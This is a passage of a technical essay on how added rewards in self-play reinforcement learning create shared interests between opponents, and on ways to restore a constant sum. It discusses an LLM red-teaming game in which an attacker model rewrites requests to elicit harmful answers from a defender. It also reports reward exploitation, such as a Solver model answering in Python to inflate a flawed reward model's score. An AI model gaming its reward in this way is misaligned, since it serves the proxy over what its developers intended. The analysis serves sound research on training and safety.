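| Resign | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Play on | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1 | −0.6 |

Seat 1 gains 0.1 by resigning, and seat 0 gains 0.5. More generally, a losing seat gains by resigning when its chance of winning is below cT/2, which is 15% here. If the rules don't allow resignation, it can get nearly the same result by leaving itself open to a quick defeat.

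A policy trained this way resigns positions that it would sometimes have won. In a real match, which has no penalty per turn, each resignation could reduce the expected outcome reward by up to 0.3. The policy also gets less practice at coming back from behind, because it resigns those games instead of playing them out.

If each turn instead gives both seats a reward of 0.01, seat 0 can win at once for a return of 1, or wait 30 turns and then win for 1.3. Waiting also raises seat 1's return from −1 to −0.7. Seat 0's return is 2 lower for a loss than for a win, so the extra 0.3 makes waiting worthwhile as long as it lowers seat 0's chance of winning by less than 15 percentage points.

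Discounting also makes the length of a game matter, but in a zero-sum game it doesn't create a common interest. With γ = 0.99, a win after 30 turns is worth 0.74 and a loss is worth −0.74. The total is still zero, and the winner wants to finish sooner while the loser wants to hold out. Under chess scoring, however, the two scores total 1, so the discounted total after T turns is γᵀ. A draw is worth 0.5 to each player now but only 0.37 after 30 turns, so both benefit from agreeing to it early. Subtracting ½ from each score removes this incentive without changing the players' incentives when γ = 1.

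A penalty on the length of a seat's own messages differs from a per-turn penalty. If a language model is penalized 0.0001 for each token it writes, cutting a message from 200 tokens to 100 reduces its penalty by 0.01 and leaves the other seat's penalty unchanged. Like the KL penalty, the length penalty is exactly an own-policy term if the seats answer the same prompt separately, but a weak coupling remains in a conversation.

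The coupling is stronger when the penalty adds up over a conversation of variable length. At 200 tokens a message, each extra turn lowers a seat's reward by 0.02, and both seats can avoid that penalty by ending the conversation. Fixing the number of messages removes this shared incentive and still rewards each seat for being brief.

### OpenAI Five and the price of gold

Intermediate rewards can create a larger common interest, because engineers often give them substantial weights. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, shows both the problem and a remedy. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building, the ancient. They also collect gold to buy equipment. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions per hero.

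According to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the team chose the rewards at the start of the project from its knowledge of the game and made only minor changes afterwards. The weights published in 2018 agree closely with the final ones:

| Event | 2018 weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | 0.006 |
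| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 |
| Outermost tower, from full health to destroyed | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Enemy ancient, from full health to destroyed, including the win | 10 | 10 |

The gold reward goes to the hero who collects it, and the reward for winning goes to every hero on the team. At these weights, collecting 1,000 gold earns a hero a reward of 6, compared with 10 for winning the game. Heroes keep the reward when they spend the gold.

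Suppose two equal teams leave each other alone until every hero has collected an extra 1,000 gold. Each hero gains 6, which is more than the 5 it can expect from winning half the time, and the teams can still fight for the win afterwards. Both teams therefore benefit from the truce, but whether it would last depends on how much a team could gain from a surprise attack, as with the bonus for a draw.

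The design also makes late farming less valuable. Heroes collect rewards faster as they grow stronger during a game, so the developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, 1,000 gold is worth a reward of only 1.3. This reduces the gain from a long truce but doesn't remove it. At a steady 100 gold per minute, an endless truce would still be worth about 11.7 to each hero, before the usual discounting.

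The developers removed the common interest by subtracting the other team's average reward:

rᵢ = ρᵢ − average of the enemy heroes' ρ

Here ρᵢ is what hero i has earned from the list, and rᵢ is the reward used in training. The rewards of all ten heroes now sum to zero. If every hero collects 1,000 gold, each gets 6 − 6 = 0. If each hero on one team collects 1,000 and each hero on the other collects 800, those on the first team get 1.2 each and those on the second get −1.2 each. Gold now counts only relative to what the other team collects. OpenAI (2018) explained that the subtraction was meant to stop the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". The announcement doesn't describe any truce that had formed, so the subtraction may have been a precaution.

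The agents also learned to defend because of the subtraction. The final list includes a reward for destroying a tower but none for protecting one. After the subtraction, destroying an outermost tower from full health adds 2.25 to each attacker's reward and subtracts 2.25 from each defender's. Saving the tower is therefore worth as much to the defenders as destroying it would have been to the attackers. Similarly, when a hero dies and loses 1, each of the five opponents gains 0.2.

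A separate setting, team spirit, controls how much a team's heroes share rewards. At 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and at 1 all five receive the team's average. The developers raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training, because individual rewards make it easier to learn basic skills and shared ones encourage teamwork. Averaging within a team doesn't change that team's total, so the sum across the two teams stays at zero.

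A fixed total reward doesn't guarantee that the agents play to win. A lead of about 1,670 gold per hero earns as much reward as winning, so in principle a team could overvalue gold. Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, but they note that its guarantees don't apply here. In practice, the agent often gave up gold to attack towers as a group, as professional players do.

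Training without intermediate rewards was possible but slow. When OpenAI rewarded a one-against-one agent only for winning or losing, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best version. In a small test on the full game, Berner and colleagues trained an agent only on the result. It reached a rating of 155, well above the roughly 105 of a hand-written program that could beat beginners, but it needed far more games than the agent with intermediate rewards.

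Fighting games use a similar mixture. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that combines the damage a fighter inflicts, the damage it receives and a bonus for winning. Its designers chose it so that the better policy always has the higher expected reward, but the two fighters' total reward can still vary. If dealing a point of damage adds 1 to a fighter's reward and receiving a point subtracts 1, the two fighters' damage terms sum to zero. If receiving a point subtracts only 0.5, two fighters who each deal 10 points of damage both gain 5, and the better fighter can still have the higher expected reward.

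### Fading out the reward for standing

Another remedy is to fade intermediate rewards out, as in the sumo training that OpenAI presented. That work is by Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, who trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" on four contests. Besides sumo, these were a race to opposite goals, a game in which one robot blocks another's way, and a penalty shoot-out. A robot that can't yet stand will almost never win by accident, so the researchers first rewarded basic movement. The reward at each step was

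rₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) · (R if the game ends at step t, otherwise 0)

where sₜ is the movement reward and R is the reward for the result. The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 for the shoot-out. This took up about 10–15% of a typical run.

Some of the movement rewards cancelled between the two sides. In the shoot-out, the kicker lost reward in proportion to the ball's distance from the goal, and the defender gained the same amount. The reward for staying upright didn't cancel, because each humanoid received 5 for every step it stood and lost 5 for every step it didn't. Two wrestlers who left each other standing therefore both gained reward.

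To test the effect of the fading, Bansal and colleagues trained other robots with the full movement reward added to the result throughout. In sumo, a win was worth 1,000. With their discount factor of 0.995, a reward of 5 at every step forever is worth 5/0.005, also 1,000. Leaving aside the smaller movement terms, standing without fighting in a long enough bout was therefore worth nearly as much as an immediate, certain win. An even fight that ended at once would have been worth 0 on average.

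The robots behaved much as one would expect from this calculation. In sumo they learned to stand and move toward the centre of the ring, which the movement reward also encouraged. In the shoot-out, the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it. At each of several points in training, these robots played 800 games against robots whose movement rewards had faded. The robots with faded rewards won by a clear margin in both contests.

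These results show that a permanent reward for movement can distract a robot from winning. They are weaker evidence of cooperation, because a robot that had learned only to keep its balance would behave much like one that was also sparing its opponent. Fading out the movement reward removes either problem once α reaches zero, provided training continues long enough for the robots to unlearn their old habits.

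Fading out a shaping term can't remove a common interest created by the reward for the final result. In sumo, the winner received 1,000 and the loser −1,000, but a draw cost both robots 1,000. The total was 0 after a decisive bout and −2,000 after a draw. This gave the robots a shared interest in avoiding draws, which probably encouraged them to fight. But a robot that could no longer win had no reason to hold out for a draw, since it would get −1,000 either way.

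### A race in which the total varies

Sometimes the total reward varies by design. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drone policies together in a race they describe as general-sum. A drone receives 10 for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and another 50 for completing a lap first. It is penalized for crashes and sharp turns.

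When both drones pass a gate, the leader earns 10 and the follower earns 5. This is equivalent to 7.5 for each drone plus a transfer of 2.5 from the follower to the leader. The 7.5 rewards both drones for getting round the course, but this hardly conflicts with racing, because passing gates quickly is also how a drone wins. In Dota 2, by contrast, collecting gold in peace postpones the fight that decides the game.

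Pasumarti and colleagues compared this scheme with the usual reward for progress toward the next gate, with and without an extra reward for overtaking. Their scheme did better, especially on tracks with obstacles, where a drone sometimes has to move away from the next gate to reach it. Its policies also transferred more reliably to real drones, and they learned to overtake and block even though no term directly rewarded either.

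Making this race zero-sum would give the leader more to gain from knocking its rival out of the air. If we subtracted each drone's reward from the other's, the leader would earn 5 for a gate that both drones passed, but 10 if its rival had crashed before reaching it. Under the original scheme, the leader earns 10 in both cases.

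## Added rewards in language-model self-play

In the drone race, the designers deliberately let the total reward vary. The total also varies by design in some language-model systems, while in others it varies as a side effect of rewarding correct formatting or short answers. One copy of the model often sets a task that the other carries out, so the two roles can have quite different rewards.

### A quality score for both seats

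Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, trained a model on questions that it wrote itself. One network plays two roles. As the Challenger it writes questions, and as the Solver it writes several answers to each one. A reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, gives each answer a score. V is the average score for a question. In the zero-sum version, the expected rewards for that question are

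Solver: V

Challenger: −V

The Challenger earns more for questions that the Solver answers badly. Both roles also have a KL penalty for diverging from the original model, which Kuba and colleagues consider essential for keeping the questions meaningful. Their published formula puts the K1 estimator in the loss, where its average gradient is zero. If the code follows the formula, the penalty did little to hold the Challenger near the original model.

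In some experiments, the zero-sum version eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most questions in Python, even when code was clearly no help. A constant sum can't prevent this, because it gives the two roles opposite interests in a score that may still measure helpfulness poorly. The Challenger could discourage the habit by finding questions on which Python answers score badly, but few exist if the reward model overrates Python almost everywhere. Kuba and colleagues used a more reliable reward model for their final comparisons.

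They also added a second score, which comes from the original model and ranges from 0 to 7. Two of the points are for the question: whether the task is identifiable, and whether the instruction is clear, specific and well structured. The other five are for the answer, including whether it is complete, well written and easy for the user to understand. If Q is the average quality score for a question, the expected rewards become

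Solver: V + Q

Challenger: −V + Q

Total: 2Q

Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the game is "no longer zero-sum", and report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely.

The quality score is a coupled term. Suppose a clear question scores 7 with a careful answer and 4 with a careless one, while a garbled one scores 3 and 2 respectively. The four-term check on the total gives 14 − 8 − 6 + 4 = 4. The two points for the question depend only on the Challenger and don't affect how the Solver learns, because training compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. The shared interest comes from rewarding the Challenger for good answers.

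The following scores show how this changes the Challenger's choice:

| Question | V | Q | Challenger, zero-sum | Challenger, with quality score | Solver, with quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and clear | 3 | 7 | −3 | 4 | 10 |
| Hard but clear | 1 | 6 | −1 | 5 | 7 |
| Garbled | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In the zero-sum game, the garbled question gives the Challenger its highest reward. With the quality score added, the hard but clear question does, as the designers intended. But if that question's quality score were 4 instead of 6, the Challenger would get 3 for it and a higher reward for the easy question, which is also best for the Solver. A harder question raises the Challenger's reward only if the reward model's score falls by more than the quality score does. If the two scores always rose and fell by the same amount, every question would give the Challenger the same reward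 and the competition would disappear. The published formula adds the two scores without a weight, so their relative influence depends on their scales.

The two roles share an interest in raising the quality score only until it reaches its maximum of 7. Once nearly every exchange scores 7, the sum of their rewards stays near 14 and they can compete only over V. Until then, both roles can gain by writing text that the original model overrates.

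### What the win rates show

Kuba and colleagues tested the two versions on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also trained a model with GRPO on an existing set of prompts. The original model would win a third of comparisons with itself, since ties count separately.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the GRPO model |
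|---|---|---|
| GRPO on existing prompts | 40.9% | – |
| Zero-sum self-play | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

When training started from the original model, adding the quality score changed the AlpacaEval win rate by half a percentage point, or about four of the 805 prompts. That is smaller than the sampling error of a single win rate near 40%, which is about 1.7 points. All three methods improved on the original model, but these figures don't show which is best.

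The results are further apart when self-play starts from the GRPO model. The version with the quality score rose from 40.9% to 43.1%, while the zero-sum version fell to 40.0%. The 3.1-point gap is about 25 prompts, eight of them from Vicuna, a set of 80 open-ended questions where the win rates were 46.3% and 36.3%. This is better evidence that the quality score helps, but it doesn't show that the shared interest is the reason. The score also gave the Solver a second judge, which may have improved its answers without any change in the Challenger. A version that gave the quality score only to the Solver would help separate the two effects.

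### Small rewards around a zero-sum game

The red-teaming game of Liu, Jiang and colleagues keeps its main reward zero-sum. An attacker receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it, and a defender answers the new prompt. A classifier then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the defender refused. In the table, h, f, m and v are fixed amounts.

| What the reward depends on | Attacker | Defender | Total |
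|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is harmless | −h if so, +h if not | +h if so, −h if not | 0 |
| Whether the defender refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones | −f if so, +f if not | +f if so, −f if not | 0 |
| Whether a role uses the required format | ±m | ±m | −2m to 2m |
| Whether the rewritten prompt is still harmful or still benign, like the original | ±v | None | ±v |

If g is the defender's reward from the first two rows, mA and mD are the format rewards, and vA is the faithfulness reward, then

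Attacker: −g + mA + vA

Defender: g + mD

Total: mA + mD + vA

The faithfulness reward ensures that the defender sees benign prompts as well as harmful ones, so it can't win by refusing everything. This is an own-policy term, because the attacker writes first and the classifier needs only the attacker's prompt to judge faithfulness. The format reward is nearly an own-policy term too. A confusing prompt might make the defender lose track of the format, but the attacker gets no reward for that. If both roles always earn these rewards, the total stays at 2m + v and they can't increase it by cooperating.

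Training also divides each role's advantages by their standard deviation, so the two roles' advantages may no longer be equal and opposite even if their rewards are. This doesn't change either role's best response, because multiplying all of a role's payoffs by the same positive number keeps its options in the same order. The test for a constant sum should therefore use the rewards before this step.

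### The safety theorem and its proof

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt in a way the reward model counts as safe. In the theorem, the defender's payoff r lies between −1 and 1, with −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a refusal.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender's equilibrium policy gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker who always sent that prompt would leave the defender with −1. The attacker's equilibrium policy must do at least as well, so the defender must already be getting −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so the two policies aren't an equilibrium.

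The argument depends on opposed payoffs, since the attacker seeks an unsafe answer only because it gains when the defender loses. If an added reward made a harmless exchange worth more to the attacker, it would have no reason to exploit the defender's weakness, and that weakness could remain.

The training objective does pay for other things, and an appendix addresses the difference. Liu and colleagues write that treating the format and faithfulness rewards as changes to the payoffs "would break the zero-sum structure". They treat them instead as limits on the policies that each role may use. An allowed attacker follows the format and still produces benign prompts, and an allowed defender follows the format and doesn't refuse benign prompts. Within those limits, the payoff is r alone. Since nobody can enforce such limits exactly on a neural network, training uses penalties:

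Attacker minimises: E[r] + λ · Reg(πA)

Defender maximises: E[r] − λ · Reg(πD)

Here Reg measures how far a policy violates the constraints, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalized game approaches the constrained game as λ goes to infinity, and that the approximation error is bounded when λ is finite but large enough.

For own-policy penalties, a stronger result holds. By the cross-subtraction argument, the penalised game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoff is

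r + λ · Reg(πA) − λ · Reg(πD)

This is true for any λ, however small. The safety theorem doesn't follow automatically, because the payoff is no longer r alone and an attacker may skip an attack whose penalty exceeds its gain.

The faithfulness reward probably doesn't protect many weaknesses in this way. The attacker gains 2(h + f) when it gets a harmful answer instead of a safe refusal, and loses 2v when it turns a benign request into a harmful prompt. But half of the requests are already harmful, and any harmful prompt counts as faithful to those, so the attacker can use the same prompt there without losing the 2v.

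### Where the constraint argument needs repair

The appendix overstates its case when it says the theorem applies "verbatim" once constraints replace the extra rewards. The proof relies on an attacker that always sends one prompt and a defender that refuses everything. The constraints rule out that defender, and they also rule out that attacker if its prompt is harmful.

The proof still works if it is modified so that the attacker sends the damaging prompt only when the request is harmful, and the defender refuses harmful prompts while answering benign ones safely. If the defender's equilibrium policy gave an unsafe answer to some harmful prompt, the attacker's best response would hold the defender to −1 on every harmful request, and the defender could do better by refusing those prompts. The same reasoning applies to benign prompts, as long as each has a safe answer. But the guarantee now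 applies only to prompts that an allowed attacker may send.

The appendix also leaves out the KL penalty, although the return includes it. The defender's KL penalty is a coupled term because it depends on the attacker's prompt. The KL penalty also behaves differently from the other penalties as its weight grows, because a very large coefficient would keep both roles at the original model, whether or not that model is safe.

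With the coefficient of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used, the penalty mostly limits the attacker. As in piKL, the attacker's best policy multiplies each prompt's probability under the original model by exp(reward/0.01), then normalizes. If the outcome reward ranges from −1 to 1, this factor is at most e²⁰⁰ times larger for a successful attack than for a failed one. If the defender is vulnerable to an 80-token prompt that has a probability of e⁻²⁴⁰ under the original model, or 3 nats per token, even the best attacker policy would send it with a probability of only about e⁻⁴⁰. Training would never produce the prompt, so the defender might never learn to answer it safely. Such low probabilities aren't unusual, since the original model's perplexity on the trained attacker's prompts was 24.7, or about 3.2 nats per token. But a family of similar prompts can be much more likely than any one of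 them, so this problem mainly affects attacks unlike the rest.

The penalty limits the defender much less. If the original model refuses a prompt once in 1,000 times, always refusing it adds a divergence of 6.9 nats, which results in a penalty of 0.07. Avoiding an unsafe answer raises the defender's reward by at least 1.

During training, the defender's answers were harmless nearly 100% of the time. This shows only that the defender can handle its current attacker, though Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that the penalties are strong enough. On a separate set of adversarial harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 74% before self-play and 37% after. A comparable model trained only as a defender, on fixed prompts, gave harmful answers to 51%. The self-play model was still far from the theorem's safe equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues note that reaching an exact equilibrium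 is difficult in practice.

### A length penalty that pays for long games

Giving rewards at every turn can leave more room for both players to gain. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Hanabi gives both players the same reward, so the sum of their rewards varies by design. In the two competitive games, the results are zero-sum but the added rewards aren't.

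A player receives 0.05 for each valid action. An invalid action costs 10 and ends the game. A win at tic-tac-toe is worth 2 and a loss −2, so a losing player can't save anything by making an invalid move. The added reward for a reply of l tokens is

0.5 · max(0, 1 − (l − 11)/(2048 − 11))

Yuan and colleagues call this a length penalty, but the formula as printed gives short replies a positive reward. An 11-token reply gets 0.5, a 200-token reply gets 0.45, and a reply of 2,048 tokens or more gets nothing. With the format reward, a valid 200-token reply gets about 0.50. Each turn's return includes all the player's later rewards, without discounting, so training can reinforce a move because it makes the game longer.

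With 200-token replies throughout, the returns in tic-tac-toe are:

| Result | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins on its third turn | 3.51 | −0.99 | 2.52 |
| First player wins on its fifth turn | 4.52 | 0.01 | 4.53 |
| Draw on a full board | 2.52 | 2.01 | 4.53 |

If the first player delays a certain win by two turns, both players gain 1.01. Under the formula, the length penalty becomes a coupled term that rewards both players for long games.

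Players have little chance to use it in these games. In tic-tac-toe, an opponent will usually block a win that a player puts off, and good play by both sides fills the board anyway. In Kuhn poker, the first player can check or bet, and gets another turn only if it checks and the second player then bets. An extra 0.50 is large when a player can win or lose at most 2 chips, but in one equilibrium of ordinary Kuhn poker the first player already checks every time. That remains an equilibrium with the added payments, because the second player gets exactly one turn whatever it does and the first player has an extra reason to check. In a longer game with safe ways to wait, the same payments could have the same effect as the entropy bonus in the drawn endgame.

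*Strat-Reasoner* (2026) uses the same format rewards and length-formula constants as MARSHAL, but with min in place of max. The length term is then zero up to 2,048 tokens and negative beyond that, so a 3,000-token reply receives −0.23. Extra turns therefore no longer add a length reward, and each player can avoid the penalty by keeping its replies within the limit. Only the format reward of 0.05 per turn still favours longer games. The word "penalty" fits this version better, so the max in MARSHAL may be a misprint.

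### Grading the reasoning

Feng and colleagues have GPT-4 grade the reasoning in SPIRAL's games, and apply the grades to the advantages instead of the rewards. If the two seats' advantages are A and −A, and each seat gets its own grades, the signals they learn from are

Seat 0: A · φ₀ + 0.2ψ₀

Seat 1: −A · φ₁ + 0.2ψ₁

Total: A · (φ₀ − φ₁) + 0.2(ψ₀ + ψ₁)

The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the reasoning would carry over to other subjects. It combines grades for abstract concepts, clear structure and general principles. The score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions.

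Suppose seat 0 wins and A is 0.8. If seat 0's reasoning gets the top grades, its signal is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. If seat 1 has φ = 0.5 and ψ = 1, its signal is −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, and the two signals sum to 0.8. With φ = 0, seat 1's signal would be 0.2 even though it lost, and seat 0's signal would still be 1.

The score φ therefore changes how much a player gains or loses, so a player who expects to lose does better with reasoning that the grader rates as useless elsewhere. In an even match, abstract reasoning increases both the reward for winning and the penalty for losing. These effects cancel on average unless abstract reasoning also helps a player win. Feng and colleagues found that φ rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 during training. This could mean that abstract reasoning was associated with winning, although ψ may also have favoured a similar style.

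The score ψ gives both players a small shared incentive to keep playing and give each other something to respond to. Under the grading instructions, games with only one or two turns get 0 by default, and players earn points for adapting to the opponent. But the grade applies once per game, so the bonus can't keep growing. Raising ψ from 0 to 1 adds 0.2 to a player's signal. At φ = 1 a win and a loss differ by 2, so this is worth at most 10 percentage points of winning probability.

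Removing ψ lowered accuracy on two sets of competition problems, from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME24 (two fewer of 30 problems) and from 60.0% to 52.5% on AMC-23 (three fewer of 40). Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered AMC-23 accuracy to 47.5% but increased AIME24 accuracy to 23.3%. Feng and colleagues suggest that too much weight on the reasoning interferes with learning to win. The benchmarks contain no games, so they don't measure whether the players had started to cooperate.

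### Meaningful play and the worst case

The case for a shared quality score is that the worst possible opponent may be useless for training. In the zero-sum version of Language Self-Play, the Challenger earns the same reward for nonsense as for a difficult question if the Solver scores equally low on both. A guarantee about the Solver's average score on any possible string would help users little. The quality score directs the Challenger toward questions that someone might ask.

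The quality score also removes the reason to expect the Solver to do well in the worst case. At a zero-sum equilibrium, the Solver's average score on any question is at least its equilibrium value, because the Challenger would otherwise ask that question more often. With the quality score, the Challenger avoids questions that lose more in quality than they gain in difficulty, so the Solver may remain weak on them. Many real users write vague or untidy questions. When training started from the GRPO model, the version with the quality score did worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues think this is probably because their method favours questions in a structured, orderly style.

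The red-teaming game gives the attacker and defender no shared score. The benign requests and the faithfulness reward keep play meaningful, because they prevent the defender from succeeding by refusing everything. To preserve the quality of ordinary conversation, Liu and colleagues add a supervised loss on a fixed set of example answers, which rewards neither role for what happens in the game. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to reason before answering, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to 21.0% without this loss, but rose to 38.1% with it. The loss also made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful answers on the separate adversarial prompts from 27% to 37%.

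Fixed requests make this approach easier, because the attacker always has something sensible to rewrite. In Language Self-Play, the Challenger writes its own questions, so its reward has to encourage clear ones. Rewarding it only on the two criteria that assess the question would do this without also rewarding questions that are easy to answer well. Subtracting the whole quality score from the Challenger's reward would make the game zero-sum again, but would also reward the Challenger for writing unclear questions.

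## Restoring the constant sum

Subtracting one seat's added reward from the other's is only one way to restore a constant sum, and every way has drawbacks. The drawn endgame is a convenient test for them. In it, seat 0 can end the game for an expected result of 0.5, or play on to a draw while an entropy bonus adds 0.693 to each seat's return.

### Keeping the term in the loss

One way to restore the constant sum is to compute each player's return from the outcome reward alone and put the added term, such as an entropy bonus or KL penalty, in the loss. The two players' returns then sum to zero.

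This needs no extra computation, and in at least one game it was enough for superhuman play. The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues had only the game's outcome in its return, with an entropy bonus in the loss function. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

The drawback is that the policy learns nothing about the future from the term, and a KL penalty needs an estimator other than K1 to be useful.

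Entropy and KL divergence can go in the loss because they are functions of the policy's probabilities and so have a gradient at any given position. Many other terms, such as a reward for capturing a piece or reaching a new state, have no such gradient and have to enter a return. An engineer can give such a reward a separate return with a discount factor of zero, so that it credits only the action that earned it. A player would then learn to pick up gold but not to arrange a truce that lets it pick up more. But it could still learn to accept a draw that immediately rewards both players.

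### Cross-subtraction

Cross-subtraction leaves the term in the return and charges it to the other seat. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, give a version for games with many moves. If the moving seat plays action a in situation s, and r is its outcome reward for that move, the rewards are

moving seat: r − η log( π(a | s) / μ(a | s) )

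other seat: −r + η log( π(a | s) / μ(a | s) )

Here μ is a reference policy and η is the weight. The mover loses reward when it takes an action that its policy makes more likely than μ does, and the opponent gains the same amount. These changes cancel on every move of every sampled game, so the players' total reward doesn't depend on how long the game lasts. Leaving out μ gives an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty.

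With cross-subtraction, each seat in the endgame gains 0.693 for its own random moves and loses 0.693 for the other's, so playing on is worth 0 and seat 0 ends the game. Cross-subtraction also corrects the opposite mistake, in which a KL penalty of 0.25 made seat 0 accept a losing gamble worth −0.2. The two penalties now cancel, so playing on in the even position is worth 0 and seat 0 refuses the gamble.

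Perolat and colleagues added the term to the reward because self-play without it tends to cycle. They studied follow the regularised leader, a learning rule that adds up how well each action has done so far and favours the better ones. They prove that if the rewards depend only on the actions, and the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the policies keep returning close to where they started. With the term added, the policies converge to the equilibrium of the new game.

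The distance to equilibrium is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as exp(−ζηt), where t is training time and ζ depends on the game. ζ is roughly the smallest probability with which the opponent's moves and chance allow any of a player's situations to arise. If the opponent allows some situation only once in 1,000 games, ζ is at most 0.001 and the guarantee is very weak, though actual learning may be faster.

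### Regularised Nash dynamics

The transformed game's equilibrium differs from the original's, and Perolat and colleagues correct for the difference in rounds. They solve the transformed game, make its solution the new reference policy μ, and solve again. As the reference improves, staying near it distorts the solution less, so η can remain large.

The earlier matrix game, with payoffs of 2, −1, −1 and 1 and an equilibrium of 0.4 for each seat, shows the effect. Starting from a uniform reference with η = 1, the rounds give:

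| Round | Row seat's probability of its first action | Column seat's probability of its first action | Combined exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.035 |

The policies spiral in toward 0.4. Without new rounds, they would stay at the values in the first row.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepNash applied this method, called regularised Nash dynamics, to Stratego. The program used the cross-subtracted reward on every turn. After a fixed number of learning steps, the current policy became the next reference, with a gradual transition from the old one. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website and placed third in its rankings.

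For games with many moves, the 2020 proof of convergence to the original equilibrium uses a different reward, which divides each log-ratio by the opponent's probability of reaching the situation. The proof also assumes that every equilibrium gives each action positive probability, though the researchers conjecture that this isn't necessary. DeepNash's reward leaves out the division. DeepNash's results are good evidence that cross-subtraction works at scale, but they don't show that the regularisation term needs to be in the reward. Ataraxos later beat the best human player with its regularisation in the loss and far fewer training games than DeepNash.

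### Regularised Markov games

In a Markov game, the players' actions jointly determine both the rewards and the next state. Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, add the entropy of both players' moves to a single payoff. Player 1 maximises

E[outcome reward] + (1/β₁) H₁ − (1/β₂) H₂

and player 2 minimises it. H₁ and H₂ are the total entropies of the two players' moves, given the history of play, and β₁ and β₂ set how much each counts.

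Subtracting each seat's entropy bonus from the other seat's payoff keeps the sum constant. The resulting game provably has a value, meaning a payoff that seat 0 can guarantee and seat 1 can hold it to, even if the weights differ or one seat has no entropy bonus. If the weight in the endgame is 0.01 for seat 0 and 0.02 for seat 1, playing on earns them bonuses of 0.693 and 1.386. Seat 0 therefore receives 0.693 − 1.386 = −0.693, and seat 1 receives 0.693.

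In *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022) use equal entropy weights and have the players take turns following their own gradients. Without entropy, this learning rule can cycle. With a fixed weight τ, it converges to the regularised game's only equilibrium, and if τ shrinks to zero at the right speed, it converges to an equilibrium of the original game. The error after k steps is at most proportional to k^(−1/3), so reducing this bound tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps. Cen and colleagues guarantee the same reduction with about ten times as many iterations, but their method is more complicated and solves a series of matrix games. Zeng and colleagues' analysis covers policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

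Entropy can change the payoff a lot in a long game. For any fixed pair of policies, Zeng and colleagues bound the change by τ log m / (1 − γ), where m is the larger of the two players' action counts. With τ = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1.39, which is more than a win is worth in the running example.

These theorems cover games in which each seat's entropy bonus is also subtracted from its opponent's reward. Code that only adds each seat's entropy to its own rewards implements a different game, and over many moves the difference can change the outcome. In the endgame, seat 0 stops in the version the theorems cover but plays on in the version the code implements.

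### What cross-subtraction rewards instead

After cross-subtraction, each seat gains by lowering the other's bonus. The game is zero-sum, but it isn't the original game of winning and losing.

Suppose seat 0 can play on from a position where it has four harmless moves every turn, while seat 1 always has exactly one move that saves the draw. Over 50 moves, seat 0 earns an entropy bonus of 0.693 and seat 1 earns almost nothing. After cross-subtraction, playing on is worth 0.693 to seat 0 and −0.693 to seat 1. Seat 0 still gives up its winning chances, now partly because cross-subtraction rewards it for limiting seat 1's safe moves.

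With a KL penalty toward uniform play, cross-subtraction creates this problem. Seat 0 would otherwise get 0 for playing on and would end the game, but cross-subtraction transfers about 0.0139 from seat 1 to seat 0 for every forced move, so seat 0 again prefers the draw.

The entropy version also rewards a player for having more legal moves. If both players move at random, one choosing among 40 moves and the other among 4, the first gains 0.023 per pair of moves. Over 50 pairs that adds up to 1.15, which is more than the reward for a win. A KL penalty toward uniform play avoids this.

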